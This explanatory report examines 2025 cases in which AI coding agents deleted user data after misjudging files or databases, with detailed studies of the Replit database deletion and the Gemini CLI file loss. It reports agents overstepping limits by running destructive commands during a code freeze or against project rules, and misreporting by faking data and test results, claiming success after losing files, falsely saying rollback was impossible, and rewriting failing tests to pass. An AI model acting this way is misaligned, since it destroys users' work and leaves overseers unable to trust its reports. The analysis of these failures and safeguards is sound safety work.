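# AI Agents That Destroyed User Data in 2025 After Misjudging the State of Their Environment

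## What does it mean for an agent to destroy data by misjudging its environment?

An AI coding agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that works towards a goal by issuing commands on a computer and reading the results. Programmers use agents to write and test software, and people who have never programmed use them to build applications from plain English descriptions. In 2025 several agents deleted data that their users wanted to keep, including a company's live database, a folder of project files, and the contents of entire drives. The users had not asked for these deletions, and no attacker had caused them. Where the records are good enough to tell, the agent was wrong about the state of the files or database it was working on, and its command would have been routine cleanup if the agent had been right.

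These cases are among many in which coding agents misused their access to files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of such misuse, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Among the 207 that described confirmed harm or a working attack, 39% involved deletion and 44% involved writing, such as replacing real source code with stubs. The collection can't show how common such losses are, because people don't file reports when their agents behave well. The losses continued after 2025. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists a case from July 2026 in which a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wiped a production database.

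### The agent loop

A session starts when the user opens the agent in a project folder and types a request. The harness, the software around the model, sends the model this request and a description of the available tools. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request such as "read this file" or "run this command". The harness carries it out, sometimes after asking the user for approval, and returns the output to the model as text. The model reads the output and produces the next tool call. Zhong and colleagues point out that a session can run to hundreds of these rounds.

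Some tools do one narrow job, such as editing a file, but the shell runs any command that a person could type at a terminal. It normally runs with the user's privileges, so the agent can delete whatever the user can delete. Two pieces of shell notation recur in the 2025 cases. The command `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything inside it without asking for confirmation. A tilde, `~`, stands for the user's home folder, where documents, photos and settings are usually stored.

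The environment state is what is actually true of the files, databases, settings and permissions. The model can learn about it only through the text that its commands return. The agent's belief is what it treats as true of the environment state in its commands and messages; the word does not imply consciousness. Belief and state can differ for ordinary reasons. The user may edit a file after the agent has read it, or a command may print nothing, or so much that the one important line is easy to miss. In a long session, the harness may also shorten earlier text to make room, and Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports in which this had removed the user's instructions from the text available to the model.

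Agents also often fail to notice their mistake afterwards. In 68% of the reports where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent erased a file and immediately afterwards said that no problems had occurred.

A harmless example shows the mechanism. Suppose a user wants a copy of `summary.txt` in a new folder called `backup/june`. The model proposes this command:

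`mkdir backup/june; echo "setup finished"`

The first half should create the folder, but it fails and prints an error because there is no `backup` folder to put it in. The second half then prints "setup finished". Every command returns a number, called its exit status, that indicates whether it succeeded, and zero normally means success. When a semicolon joins two commands, the shell passes on only the status of the last one. The harness therefore reports zero, and the output ends with "setup finished", below the error. If the model misses the error, its next command tries to copy `summary.txt` into a folder that does not exist. That also fails, but the user loses nothing because the original file is still in place.

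If the agent then deletes the original because it wrongly believes a copy exists, the file is gone, even though each step made sense given the one before. Zhong and colleagues list a similar real case from 2026. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, copied what turned out to be empty placeholders for documents stored in Apple's iCloud, then deleted the originals. The user lost 110 legal documents.

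The obvious precaution is a read-after-write check, in which the agent looks at the environment after a change to confirm that it took place. Listing the contents of `backup` would have been enough in the invented example. In the iCloud case, a list of file names would probably have looked fine, so the agent would have had to check the file sizes as well.

Even a correctly reported exit status can mislead an agent, because it only indicates whether the command ran, and a command that deletes the wrong folder can still run successfully. Prisma, a company that makes database tools, argues that agents steer towards a successful exit status, even adding whatever option the error message offers for skipping a safety warning.

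### What stands between a command and the data

Most harnesses ask the user before running a command that looks risky, but auto-run mode turns these requests off. Cursor's users know it as YOLO mode, and in Google's Antigravity it is called Turbo mode. Anthropic's Claude Code lets users set how often the agent checks with them, and some coders prefer fewer checks (Fortune, 2026). The appeal is understandable, since a long session can produce hundreds of approval requests. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. The user who wrote *Cursor YOLO deleted everything in my computer* had auto-run on, with only one command on the prohibited list.

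Approval prompts are not a complete defence either. They show the text of a command, but the user still has to work out what it will do. According to Docker, Mike Wolak, a developer who lost files to Claude Code in October 2025, had not turned off the permission system. (Docker sells isolated environments for running agents, so it has a commercial interest in such stories.) Other protections have gaps that users may not expect. In the forum thread *Cursor deleted all my files and programs on windows 2 times*, a member of Cursor's staff explained that the product's file-deletion protection covers only its built-in tools, not deletion commands run through the shell.

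A sandbox prevents an agent's commands from reading or changing anything outside a restricted area, though many products apply a looser version. The default sandbox for OpenAI's Codex agent confines file edits to the current project and cuts off the network, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). If a command fails inside the sandbox, the user can approve running it outside. A sandbox of this kind would stop an agent from wiping a home folder, but it does not protect the project's own files, which the agent needs to be able to change.

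A production database holds the live data of a running application, while a development database holds disposable test data. The same command works on both, and one line in a settings file may determine which one it changes. Prisma describes a case in which a request to add a single field ended with 87 tables deleted, because the settings pointed to a production database and the tool didn't check for that.

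A code freeze is an instruction to make no changes for a time. A rollback returns a project or database to an earlier saved state. On Replit, a platform for building applications with an agent, rollbacks also cover database changes, according to company documentation quoted by The Stack.

A destructive action is a command that deletes, overwrites or corrupts data. Whether the loss is permanent depends on recoverability, which means whether anyone can restore the data, how much effort or money that would take, and how likely it is to succeed. Zhong and colleagues found that 40% of the reports with a known outcome involved at least some permanent loss. Recovery was easy in 31% and took the user substantial effort in the remaining 29%.

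Reinforcement learning is the form of training most relevant to these failures. A model attempts tasks, and behaviour that earns reward becomes more likely. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. While training GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had a simulated user make edits that conflicted with the agent's work and rewarded the agent for leaving those edits alone.

### Which deletions count

This report covers cases in which an agent destroyed data that the user had not asked it to destroy, no attacker was involved, and the action would have looked reasonable if the agent's belief about its environment had been true.

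The last condition decides most cases. In November 2025, Antigravity set out to clear a project's cache, the temporary files that a program can rebuild, and ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, a Windows command that deletes everything on drive D:, according to the AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D: Drive* (2026). The same command would have been correct if it had targeted the cache folder. In July, Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI tried to create a folder, failed, and moved the user's files as though the folder existed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*. The moves would have done no damage if the folder had existed.

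Zhong and colleagues also document agents rewriting failing tests so that they pass. This does not count as misjudging the environment, even if good work is lost, because no fact about the files would make it a sensible way to repair a program. Prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or file it reads, does not count either.

The study doesn't show how many cases qualify, because Zhong and colleagues classify model failures by what the model did. They sort them into wrong actions (130 reports), unfollowed instructions (56) and prompt injection (21), with some overlap. False beliefs could have caused many of the wrong actions and some of the unfollowed instructions.

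An agent can also destroy data when it understands its environment but does something the user has forbidden. In one of the reports, Claude Code ran `git stash drop`, which deletes work the user has set aside for later, even though the project's rules prohibited it. Three days of work were lost. The agent later wrote that it tends to "skip the step of checking the rules". Checking the files more closely would not have helped, because the rule applied whatever the stash contained. Such checks correct false beliefs about the environment, but they do little when an agent ignores what it has read.

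The deletion of a production database by Replit's agent in July 2025 contains both elements. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, had imposed a code freeze, which Fortune (2025) describes as a measure to prevent any changes to production systems. The agent deleted the database anyway and later reported that it had taken the database to be empty. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs galore* (2025), it then incorrectly told Lemkin that rollback could not restore the data. The case qualifies, but the misjudgment was not the only fault, because the freeze would have prohibited the command even if the database had been empty.

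### The 2025 cases

The false-belief column in the table below is the hardest to fill, because the main evidence is often an after-the-fact account, the explanation an agent gives of its own action when questioned later. In December 2025, Claude Code ran a deletion command on a Mac, and the last folder listed in the command was `~/`, the home folder. After reading the log, Claude explained that the agent had included `~/` "accidentally" (quoted in Willison, 2025). That explanation is accurate about the command, but it doesn't establish what the agent believed `~/` was, or whether it had any belief about it.

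Four of the eight cases have this gap. The table includes them because they appear to meet the first three conditions and nothing suggests that the agent meant to wipe the machine, but a stricter reader could exclude them. One is the August deletion that a user described in fegome90-cmd, *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command ('rm -rf ~') During Development Session*. The Antigravity outcome comes from The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025). The Claude Code rows rely mainly on Docker, and their dates are those of the users' public reports.

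| Date in 2025 | Product | Loss | False belief | Did the data come back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Cursor | Everything on the user's computer | Unknown; an attempt to delete old files had just failed | Yes, after some hours; the user had copies online |
| 18 July | Replit | Live records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies | The database was empty (the agent's later account); afterwards, that rollback was impossible | Yes, through rollback |
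| 21 July | Gemini CLI | All but one of the files the agent moved | A new folder existed | No; attempts to revert failed |
| 13 August | Cursor | Personal documents and settings on a Mac | Unknown | No recovery reported; the user had no Time Machine backup |
| 21 October | Claude Code | All files belonging to the user | Unknown; the logs lack the exact command | Not reported |
| 27 November | Antigravity | The contents of drive D: | The command pointed at the project's cache folder | Largely not from the drive; most files had copies elsewhere |
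| 28 November | Claude Code | The user's home folder | `~` meant a stray folder of that name | Not reported |
| 8 December | Claude Code | The home folder on a Mac | Unknown; the list of folders to delete ended in `~/` | No, according to Docker |

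## What did Replit's agent get wrong when it deleted a production database?

Jason Lemkin's project was less than ten days old when Replit's agent deleted its data. Lemkin was trying out vibe coding, describing an application in plain English and leaving the code to an agent. The Register reports that he wrote a cheerful blog post on 12 July 2025 about a prototype he had built on Replit in a few hours. He spent the following days building a web application for a database of business contacts and posting about it on X.

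He was soon hooked. On Day 7 of his count he reported $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan, guessed that he would end up paying $8,000 a month, and said he wasn't even mad about it. (Sources date the same posts a day apart, probably because of time zones. Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again* puts Day 7 on 16 July, which fits the numbering of his other posts, while The Register puts it on 17 July.)

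According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Lemkin complained on 17 July, Day 8, that the agent had spent the day covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. He also accused it of lying about a unit test, an automatic check on one small piece of code. One of the reports falsely stated that almost every system was working, according to heise's *Artificial intelligence*.

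On 18 July Lemkin announced that the agent had deleted the production database. In his post, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), he wrote that the day before he had gone back to Replit "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes", rewritten the application's core pages with the agent's help, and then lost the database. In another post he wrote that the agent had deleted it between his last session and the current one. According to Fast Company, quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he told the agent to freeze the code and returned later to find the records gone. The agent therefore probably deleted the database late on 17 July or overnight.

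When Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the whole database without permission during a freeze, it answered yes. It also told him he could not get the data back. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. LatestLY dates his post reporting this to 18 July as well.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, contacted Lemkin that Friday morning. On 20 July, Masad publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data, called this unacceptable, and announced several changes to the product. NDTV reports that he also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem.

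The lost records covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. The data were real, but heise describes the application as a demo, and Lemkin wrote in SaaStr's *We've Now Shipped 3 Vibe Coded Apps to Production* that it still hadn't shipped. "Production database" here means the database that held the real records, and there is no sign that customers depended on it. The agent's statement that it had destroyed months of work can't be right, because the project was too new.

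Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, as The Stack points out. The public evidence consists of his posts, his screenshots of the agent's replies, and Masad's confirmation. This establishes that the agent deleted data during a freeze and that rollback worked, but it shows much less about what the agent saw before it acted.

### The empty query result

According to the agent's reply in Lemkin's screenshots, it ran `npm run db:push` after a query made the database look empty. Both heise and LatestLY name this command.

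`npm run` starts a script that the project defines, so we can't be sure from its name alone what the script did. A script called `db:push` usually changes a database's structure to match the one described in the code, adding missing tables and columns and potentially removing those the code no longer mentions. This is a sensible repair for a new database that has no tables yet, since there is nothing to destroy, but in a database with more than 2,000 records it can remove whole tables and their contents.

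In the agent's account, it believed the database was empty and ran a command that would have been harmless if that were true. This makes sense up to a point, but it doesn't explain why the query returned nothing if the records were still there.

The query may have searched the wrong table or used a filter that matched no records, or the code may have failed to connect and returned an empty list instead of an error. In any of these cases, the agent was wrong about the database and could have found out by counting the rows in each table.

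It is also possible that an earlier command had already removed the records. In that case, the agent was right that the database was empty, and `db:push` did not cause the damage. Masad confirmed that the agent deleted the data, but he did not identify the command in his public statement. Without a log of the session, we can't tell which explanation is correct, although the agent's account fits a misread query better.

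Whatever the agent had seen, its repair was a poor choice, because changing a database's structure does not bring back missing records. An agent that finds an empty database that should hold records on 1,206 executives has good reason to stop and tell the user, since any further change could make recovery harder. The agent told the user it had "panicked", which doesn't help explain what it had seen.

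The model that gave the explanation may not have been the one that ran the command. Lemkin used both Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and heise reports that he had apparently switched to Sonnet by the time of the admission.

### One database for testing and for live data

Masad described the accident as an agent "in development" deleting data from the production database. According to heise, Replit was then using the same database for preview, testing and production, so the agent did not stray from one database into another, though Masad's wording suggests it did.

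In his account of the incident on SaaStr, Lemkin calls the shared database the biggest issue and accepts some of the blame, because he had never imagined that the preview and development databases would be the same.

A single shared database made changes simpler, as Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*. When the agent added a column, the live application had it too, so nobody had to apply the change separately. But every experiment also ran on the real data.

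The evidence doesn't support the claim that the agent thought it was working on test data. Its replies call the database a production database, though they came after the deletion, when Lemkin had already used the word "production". The only well-documented mistake about which database was which is Lemkin's. A more careful agent could have discovered that the database held records, but it could not have moved its repair to a safer copy because Replit hadn't provided one.

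Replit knew about the problem before July. In a post about safer vibe coding from around May 2025, Replit listed separate development and production databases among the protections it was introducing, along with a sandbox to stop the agent from erasing key files. It evidently did not launch the separate databases until after the incident. The launch post, excerpted by the news aggregator PulseAugur, begins by explaining that Replit applications had until then used a single database.

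Lemkin has since played down AI's role in the deletion. In SaaStr's *Tragedy Apps, Database Deletions, AI PR Pitches I Block on Sight* (2026), he recalls that human web agencies hired to tidy up SaaStr's site deleted the live version three times. He concludes that anything with access to a production database will eventually delete it.

### What the code freeze consisted of

heise reports that the freeze was a written rule in `replit.md`, a file of standing instructions for the agent. The rule barred the agent from making changes without explicit permission and required it to show every proposed change first. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the agent's version of the rule, which begins "NO MORE CHANGES".

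Replit could have enforced the freeze by having the harness refuse every tool call that changed a file, or by giving the agent a read-only database login. Any `db:push` command the agent proposed would then have failed. Replit offered no such control, so the software allowed the agent to make changes throughout the freeze.

Lemkin seems to have learned gradually that Replit couldn't enforce a freeze. In his post of 18 July, he complained about ignored freezes. Two days later, by The Register's dating, he wrote that there was no way to enforce one in an application like Replit, and the agent broke a new freeze seconds after he posted. He also found that Replit couldn't guarantee that running a unit test wouldn't delete a database. According to SaaStr, Replit's architecture at the time made a true freeze impossible.

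Part of the problem was that Replit had no setting that let users discuss a project without allowing edits. Lemkin wanted to keep talking to the agent during the freeze, but any message he sent might prompt it to change something. The freeze therefore required an agent built to make changes to only discuss them for hours.

The agent disregarded this instruction, which applied regardless of what the database contained. However, the harness may have cut the instruction from the agent's context before the agent ran the command. The agent quoted it afterwards, but that only shows that the text was available by then. Ignoring an instruction is a different fault in a model from no longer having it in context, although a read-only login would have stopped the command in either case.

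### The false statement about rollback

The agent told Lemkin that he could not recover the data because Replit's rollback did not support databases and because the agent had destroyed every version of this one. According to heise, the agent also denied that automatic backups existed. These claims are hard to reconcile, since the agent would have had no versions to destroy if Replit had never saved any.

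Both were wrong. Replit (2025) had announced a feature called time travel in its changelog of 16 May, two months before the deletion. On 21 May, *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) described how it worked. Soto wrote the article for Neon, which hosted Replit's databases. It is promotional, but it is useful evidence because it predates the dispute.

Each time the agent or the user reached a milestone, Replit saved a checkpoint that covered both the code and the database. Neon kept a history of every change, typically for up to seven days, and left old data in place when new data arrived, so a checkpoint didn't require copying the whole database. To restore one, Replit had Neon create a branch, a version of the database as it had stood at a chosen moment, and replaced the current database with that branch.

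A command run inside the database therefore could not easily have destroyed all its versions. Emptying the tables would have added one more change to the history, which would still have contained the earlier states.

Masad said the agent erred because it lacked access to the proper internal documentation. That would explain why it didn't know about rollback, but it told Lemkin that rollback was impossible rather than that it had no information. Fortune reports that Lemkin was unsure whether the agent had made the answer up or didn't know about the recovery options.

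The agent's message described recoverable data as unrecoverable. Whatever produced the message, the error was a false belief about the environment and didn't involve an instruction. It can't have caused the deletion, which had already happened. Believing beforehand that rollback was impossible would have given the agent a strong reason not to run `db:push`, but nothing in the published replies suggests that it considered in advance whether rollback was possible.

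The agent's statement could still have done more lasting harm than the deletion. According to SaaStr, it nearly prevented the recovery. Neon's history typically covered at most seven days, so a user who believed the agent and spent the next two weeks rebuilding the database by hand could have lost the old records permanently. Replit was selling the agent to people with no programming experience, who had good reason to ask it before reading the manual. The Stack's criticism that Lemkin should have read the manual is still partly fair, since Replit's public quick-start guide covered database rollback.

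### Points on which the reports differ

Some reports say the agent invented people to hide the deletion. SFist (2025), for example, says it deleted the database and then attempted a cover-up with fabricated reports and user data. Lemkin's posts suggest that the fabrication came first. He complained about fake data and fake reports on Day 8, before he announced the deletion, and said the agent was covering up bugs. Tom's Hardware also places the fake data on Day 8.

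It is less clear when the agent made up the 4,000 fictional people. The Register cites a LinkedIn video in which Lemkin mentions them along with the agent's other errors, but it doesn't give the day. They were most likely part of the fake data from Day 8. In any case, they would have been a poor way to conceal the deletion, since the agent admitted it as soon as Lemkin asked.

The eleven warnings in capitals are also easy to misread. The Register quotes Lemkin as having told the agent eleven times "not to do this", shortly after its sentence about the fictional people, so a reader would assume that the warnings were about inventing data. In Lemkin's written account on SaaStr, they are about changing code during a freeze. The written account is more reliable on this point, because "this" in a short extract from a video could refer to almost anything. Neither version supports the claim that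 Lemkin told the agent eleven times not to delete the database.

Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted the database, and Lemkin's other accounts all describe the deletion, but his remarks to Fortune, taken literally, imply that it never happened. He said that with hindsight he would not have relied on the agent when it told him it had deleted the database, and that if he had challenged it he would have found that it was wrong. His recollection in *Tragedy Apps* resolves the discrepancy. The agent deleted the data and then wrongly told him that they were unrecoverable, which is the claim he would have challenged.

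### What Replit changed

Replit began giving applications separate development and production databases over the weekend after the deletion. In the launch post, Replit described the feature as a beta for new applications and said existing ones would get it automatically later.

The changeover confused some users. In the Replit forum thread *Development Database?*, a user reported that the label "Development Database" had suddenly appeared above data that real customers were using. Another user replied that only the display had changed so far and that the split would come later. In the meantime, an agent or a person who trusted the label could have mistaken live data for test data.

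Some older applications kept sharing databases for much longer. An application copied under the old system could keep using the original's database. Replit set 8 June 2026 as the date for shutting down these shared databases, almost eleven months after Masad had promised to prevent such accidents "categorically".

According to Replit's documentation, the agent can now change the development database but not the production one. It can read production data through a read replica, an up-to-date copy that accepts no changes. Unlike the rule in `replit.md`, this restriction doesn't depend on the agent remembering or obeying it.

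It leaves some gaps, though. When the user publishes a new version of an application, Replit applies the agent's structural changes from the development database to the production database. If the agent removed a column in development, publishing can delete that column and its data from production. Replit flags such changes, offers a trial run on a copy, and waits for the user's approval. If the agent renamed anything, the user has to confirm that it is a renaming or Replit drops the data. The documentation also promises read-only treatment only for Replit's own production database, and the user may have connected the application to a database from another company.

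Would the separation have saved Lemkin's records? SaaStr's answer is yes, because the executive database would have been out of the agent's reach. That depends on a detail which the published accounts leave unclear. Replit now creates a production database when the user publishes the application, and Lemkin's never shipped. If he had not yet published it in Replit's sense, the 1,206 executives would have been in the development database, where the agent can still delete them. Recovery would again have depended on a checkpoint. (Whether training the agent differently would have been a better remedy is a separate matter.)

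Even with two databases, it takes some care to establish which one a program is using. Replit's documentation warns that seeing `REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT=production` on the command line does not mean the workspace is using the production database, because that variable describes Replit's own platform. The database's address is stored in `DATABASE_URL`, which has a different value in each environment. To confirm which database is in use, Replit advises comparing the addresses and looking in the production database for a record that the live application has just created.

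An agent that trusted the variable would probably treat test data as live, which is the safer mistake. But it might also tell its user that it had checked a change against production when it hadn't.

Replit's changes to rollback are harder to assess because much of the feature already existed. *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, which Replit published after the incident, lists checkpoints that capture the whole project among the protections, but Soto had already described them in May. One real improvement was that the agent now had to search Replit's documentation before answering questions about rollback.

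That search has since become more necessary because the correct answer to Lemkin's question has changed. In July 2025, one rollback restored everything because there was only one database. By June 2026, according to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback left the database unchanged by default, and users had to tick a box to include the development database. According to Replit's current documentation, a rollback reverts the development database along with the code but never changes the production database.

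Production databases have their own recovery system, called point-in-time recovery. It lets the user view old data without changing anything, then restore the database to any second within a window that is normally seven days. The user can shorten the window or turn it off. Restoring is risky because the user can go back further afterwards but not forward again. A model that relied on the 2025 rules from its training would now make users too hopeful about recovering production data, the opposite of the mistake Lemkin's agent made when it told him his data could not be recovered.

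Replit (2025) introduced the planning-only mode, called Plan mode, in its changelog on 5 September 2025. The user could ask questions and draw up a list of tasks, then switch to Build mode to have the agent carry them out. Replit's *Plan Mode*, a documentation page from May 2026, describes it as a way to plan without changing the application's code or data. This gave Lemkin much of what he had wanted during the freeze, although SaaStr had doubted in advance that the mode would amount to a true freeze. A user could stay in Plan mode throughout a freeze, but a freeze that allowed the agent to fix one urgent bug would still have depended on instructions to the agent.

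Replit's documentation from June 2026 draws a looser distinction between planning and acting. It tells users that they can ask for a plan in plain language, without a separate mode, and should say explicitly if they don't want the agent to carry it out. For the code and the development database, this is close to what Lemkin had in July 2025, when he relied on a written request that the agent might or might not follow.

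## What happened to the files in the Gemini CLI incident?

Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, lost his files on 21 July 2025. Three days earlier, Lemkin had announced the Replit deletion, which Gupta mentions in his post about the loss. Gupta calls himself a "curious product manager" who was trying out vibe coding, according to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, which reproduces a Mashable report. He ran the open-source Gemini CLI in a test folder named `claude-code-experiments`.

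Gupta's loss was small compared with Lemkin's, but the evidence is better in one respect because he published much of the exchange, including the wording of his request and several of the agent's commands. Programmers on the discussion site Hacker News then argued about whether his explanation could be right, and frontpage hosts a copy of that thread.

### The session, command by command

Gupta asked the agent to rename its working folder to "AI CLI experiments" and to move all the files in it to "anuraag_xyz project". He didn't say where the second folder should be. The agent decided to put it one level up, beside the working folder. A commenter called pmxi objected that users are supposed to open a coding agent in a project folder and have it change only what is inside, and that the request itself called for changes outside that folder.

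The agent first tried to rename the directory, but this failed. It noticed this, writing "It seems I can't rename the directory I'm currently in", and announced a different approach. At this point its belief about the environment was correct, so it could evidently recognize a visible failure.

Next, the agent ran `mkdir` to create `..\anuraag_xyz project`, where the two dots stand for the folder one level up. From then on, it assumed the new folder existed. The largest gap in the evidence is the command's output, because the agent's only later comment on it was that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently".

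A silent failure would be odd. *Shell Tool (run_shell_command)*, a page in Google's Gemini CLI documentation, lists what the harness returns to the model after every command, including normal output, error output and the exit status, and advises checking these fields to see whether the command succeeded. If `mkdir` had failed in the ordinary way, the model should have received an error message and a nonzero exit status. One commenter, gwynforthewyn, asked what the error had actually been, and the reply was another theory.

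The agent then ran the command that matters most:

`move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`

The asterisk is a wildcard that stands for every file in the current folder. The agent assumed that the destination was a folder and that the asterisk covered everything. The second assumption was wrong because on Windows this command moves files but leaves subfolders behind, as the commenter clippyplz pointed out. The agent discovered the mistake when it found the subfolders still in the project folder, and it then moved them individually.

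That look at the project folder also showed that the loose files were gone. They would have been gone whether the move had succeeded or the files had been lost, so the agent had no evidence that they had reached their destination.

Gemini CLI told Gupta that it had created the folder and moved the files, according to LatestLY, but he couldn't find the folder on his desktop. A report in the AI Incident Database adds that he asked the agent to undo its changes, which it could not do without finding the files. The agent searched for them but kept repeating that it could access only files inside the project folder, which was now empty.

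Gemini CLI ended by declaring the data lost and the failure irreversible. In the same message, it wrote that its commands had sent the files "to an unknown location", where they could still be intact. A commenter in *Another AI fail*, a discussion on the forum feddit.it, thought the agent's explanation made no sense. The explanation is weak evidence in any case, because the agent produced it after the fact.

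### Did each file overwrite the last?

In Gupta's reconstruction, `mkdir` failed and the folder never existed. When the destination of a `move` doesn't exist, he wrote, Windows treats it as a new name for the file. The agent therefore renamed the first file to `anuraag_xyz project`, then moved each remaining file to the same name, replacing the previous one until only the last was left. The common claim that the agent destroyed all but one of the files comes from this reconstruction.

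Gupta wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows command line and that AI had helped him analyse and write this part. He invited experts to correct it, and several did.

He was right about single files. If `archive` is a folder, `move notes.txt ..\archive` puts the file inside it. If nothing has that name, the same command renames the file `archive`. (Gupta wrote that the renamed file ends up in the current folder, but commenters thought he meant the folder above.) The command doesn't show whether the folder exists, so an agent that wrongly believes it does can type the correct command for moving a file into it and rename the file instead.

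His account of what happens when several files are moved at once has little support. His post cites Microsoft's documentation for the renaming, but three commenters looked there and couldn't find it. Microsoft describes `move` as a command for moving files from one directory to another and doesn't mention a missing destination. The help text built into Windows, which a post on CodeProject reproduces, does mention renaming, but only when someone is "moving only one file". A commenter called layer8 likewise wrote that Windows rejects a wildcard move to a single name with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file".

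Overwriting should also have caused an interruption. According to Microsoft, `move` asks for confirmation before it replaces an existing file unless it is running from a batch script, which is a saved list of commands. layer8 suggested that the agent might have been using batch scripts. Google's documentation describes something else: on Windows, the harness hands each command to the standard command program with `cmd.exe /c`, which runs it and exits. Microsoft doesn't spell out whether `move` asks for confirmation in that situation. If it did, the session would probably have stalled, since Google warns that commands waiting for an answer can make the tool hang. (In later versions, Google lets users switch on support for interactive commands.)

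A simpler objection, which clippyplz called the smoking gun, is that the output in Gupta's post showed no file named `anuraag_xyz project` on the desktop. If each file had replaced the one before, the last would still have been there under that name.

The subfolders make this harder to dismiss, because something named `anuraag_xyz project` should have been on the desktop after the agent tried to move them. According to the Windows help text, `move` can also rename a folder. If the name was free, moving the first subfolder should have created a folder with that name on the desktop, where Gupta would have seen it. If a leftover file already had the name, the subfolders should have stayed in the project folder, yet the agent found that folder empty.

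Windows has a second command program, PowerShell, in which `move` is another name for `Move-Item`. According to Microsoft's *Move-Item*, if the destination folder is missing, PowerShell doesn't create it but gives its name to the first file, then reports an error because a file with that name already exists. This resembles the first step of Gupta's sequence, but the other files stay where they were and no file is overwritten, so it would not have emptied the project folder. If Google's documentation matches the version Gupta had, Gemini CLI used the older program anyway.

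### Other explanations from the Hacker News thread

layer8's correction leaves a puzzle. If Windows refused the wildcard move, the loose files should have stayed in the project folder, but they had gone when the agent looked. The exception would be a project with only one loose file. The asterisk would then have matched a single name and the renaming rule would have applied, though in that case there would have been nothing to overwrite, and the renamed file should still have turned up on the desktop.

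Another commenter, llm_nerd, claimed the opposite, that a wildcard move to a missing folder on Windows creates the folder. llm_nerd called this easy to verify but posted no output. The built-in help is more consistent with layer8's claim, though it doesn't describe this exact case. A quick test on a Windows computer could settle the point, but the commenters left it unresolved.

llm_nerd also suggested what might have happened next. The files reached a new folder one level up, and the agent lost track and searched for that folder inside the project. This accounts for the failed search rather well. It doesn't account for Gupta's own search of the desktop, or for the missing entry that clippyplz noticed. It could still be right if the project folder was not directly on the desktop, because "one level up" would then have been somewhere Gupta had no reason to look.

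Two commenters suspected the harness. gwynforthewyn wondered whether `mkdir` had failed because the parent folder was outside the area the agent was allowed to change. That restriction should also have stopped `move`, leaving the files safe. daxfohl guessed that the harness had detected a destination outside the project and deleted the files instead of moving them. That would explain the empty folder, but nothing in Google's description of the shell tool suggests such behaviour, and daxfohl offered the guess only for lack of a better idea.

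### Could the files have gone to the top of the drive?

A bug report about a different program may point to another explanation. *Command doesn't work as expected when there are double quotes in it* (ProgrammerAL, 2023) describes a problem with Pulumi, a tool for setting up cloud services that also passes commands to `cmd.exe` on Windows. Pulumi was supposed to run the commands in `c:/temp`. `mkdir newdir_123` created a folder there, but with quotation marks added, `mkdir "newdir_123"` created the folder at the top of the C: drive. The output gave no sign that anything had gone wrong.

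The cause is that Node.js and `cmd.exe` use different conventions for writing a quotation mark inside a quoted command. Gemini CLI runs on Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs. Node.js puts a backslash before each inner quotation mark, a convention `cmd.exe` doesn't recognise. GitHub's coding agent described the same mismatch while repairing an unrelated application (Copilot (2026), in *Fix "filename, directory name, or volume label syntax is incorrect" on CMD/Terminal*).

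Suppose that Gemini CLI had this fault in July 2025 and that the agent put the folder's name in quotation marks. Its command would have changed on the way to Windows like this:

1. The agent writes `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`.
2. Node.js passes on `mkdir \"..\anuraag_xyz project\"`.
3. `cmd.exe` drops the quotation marks and keeps the backslashes, which leaves the path `\..\anuraag_xyz project\`.
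4. On Windows, a path that begins with a backslash starts at the top of the drive. There is no level above that, so the two dots have no effect, and the new folder is `C:\anuraag_xyz project`.

The wildcard move would have been changed in the same way and put the files in the same folder. This fits most of what commenters saw. `mkdir` gave no error because it had worked, the loose files left the project, and nothing appeared on the desktop.

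This explanation accounts for the subfolders only if the agent typed their names without quotation marks, which is normal for names that contain no spaces. If it had put quotation marks around those names too, `move` would have looked for the subfolders at the top of the drive and failed to find them.

The fault has since caused much worse damage. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a 2026 thread on Cursor's forum, a user reports that a command meant to remove one empty desktop folder was misquoted and ran against the whole drive. The user had to reinstall Windows. In another thread, *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, someone replied that the scenario was familiar and that a quoted path can be reduced to the root of the drive.

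None of these sources is about Gupta's session, so the explanation remains an inference from how similar software behaved. If it is right, the files were intact in a folder with the exact name Gupta had asked for, and a search of the whole drive would have found them.

### What would settle the question

The drive explanation seems the most likely of these, and the overwriting explanation, which the press repeated, is among the least likely. A few details would decide between them, including the exit status and error output of `mkdir` and the count that `move` prints when it finishes, such as "0 file(s) moved" in an example from the thread.

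gwynforthewyn quotes the `mkdir` command without quotation marks around the folder name, perhaps only for convenience. If the agent did leave them out, Windows would have split the name at the space and created two folders, `anuraag_xyz` and `project`.

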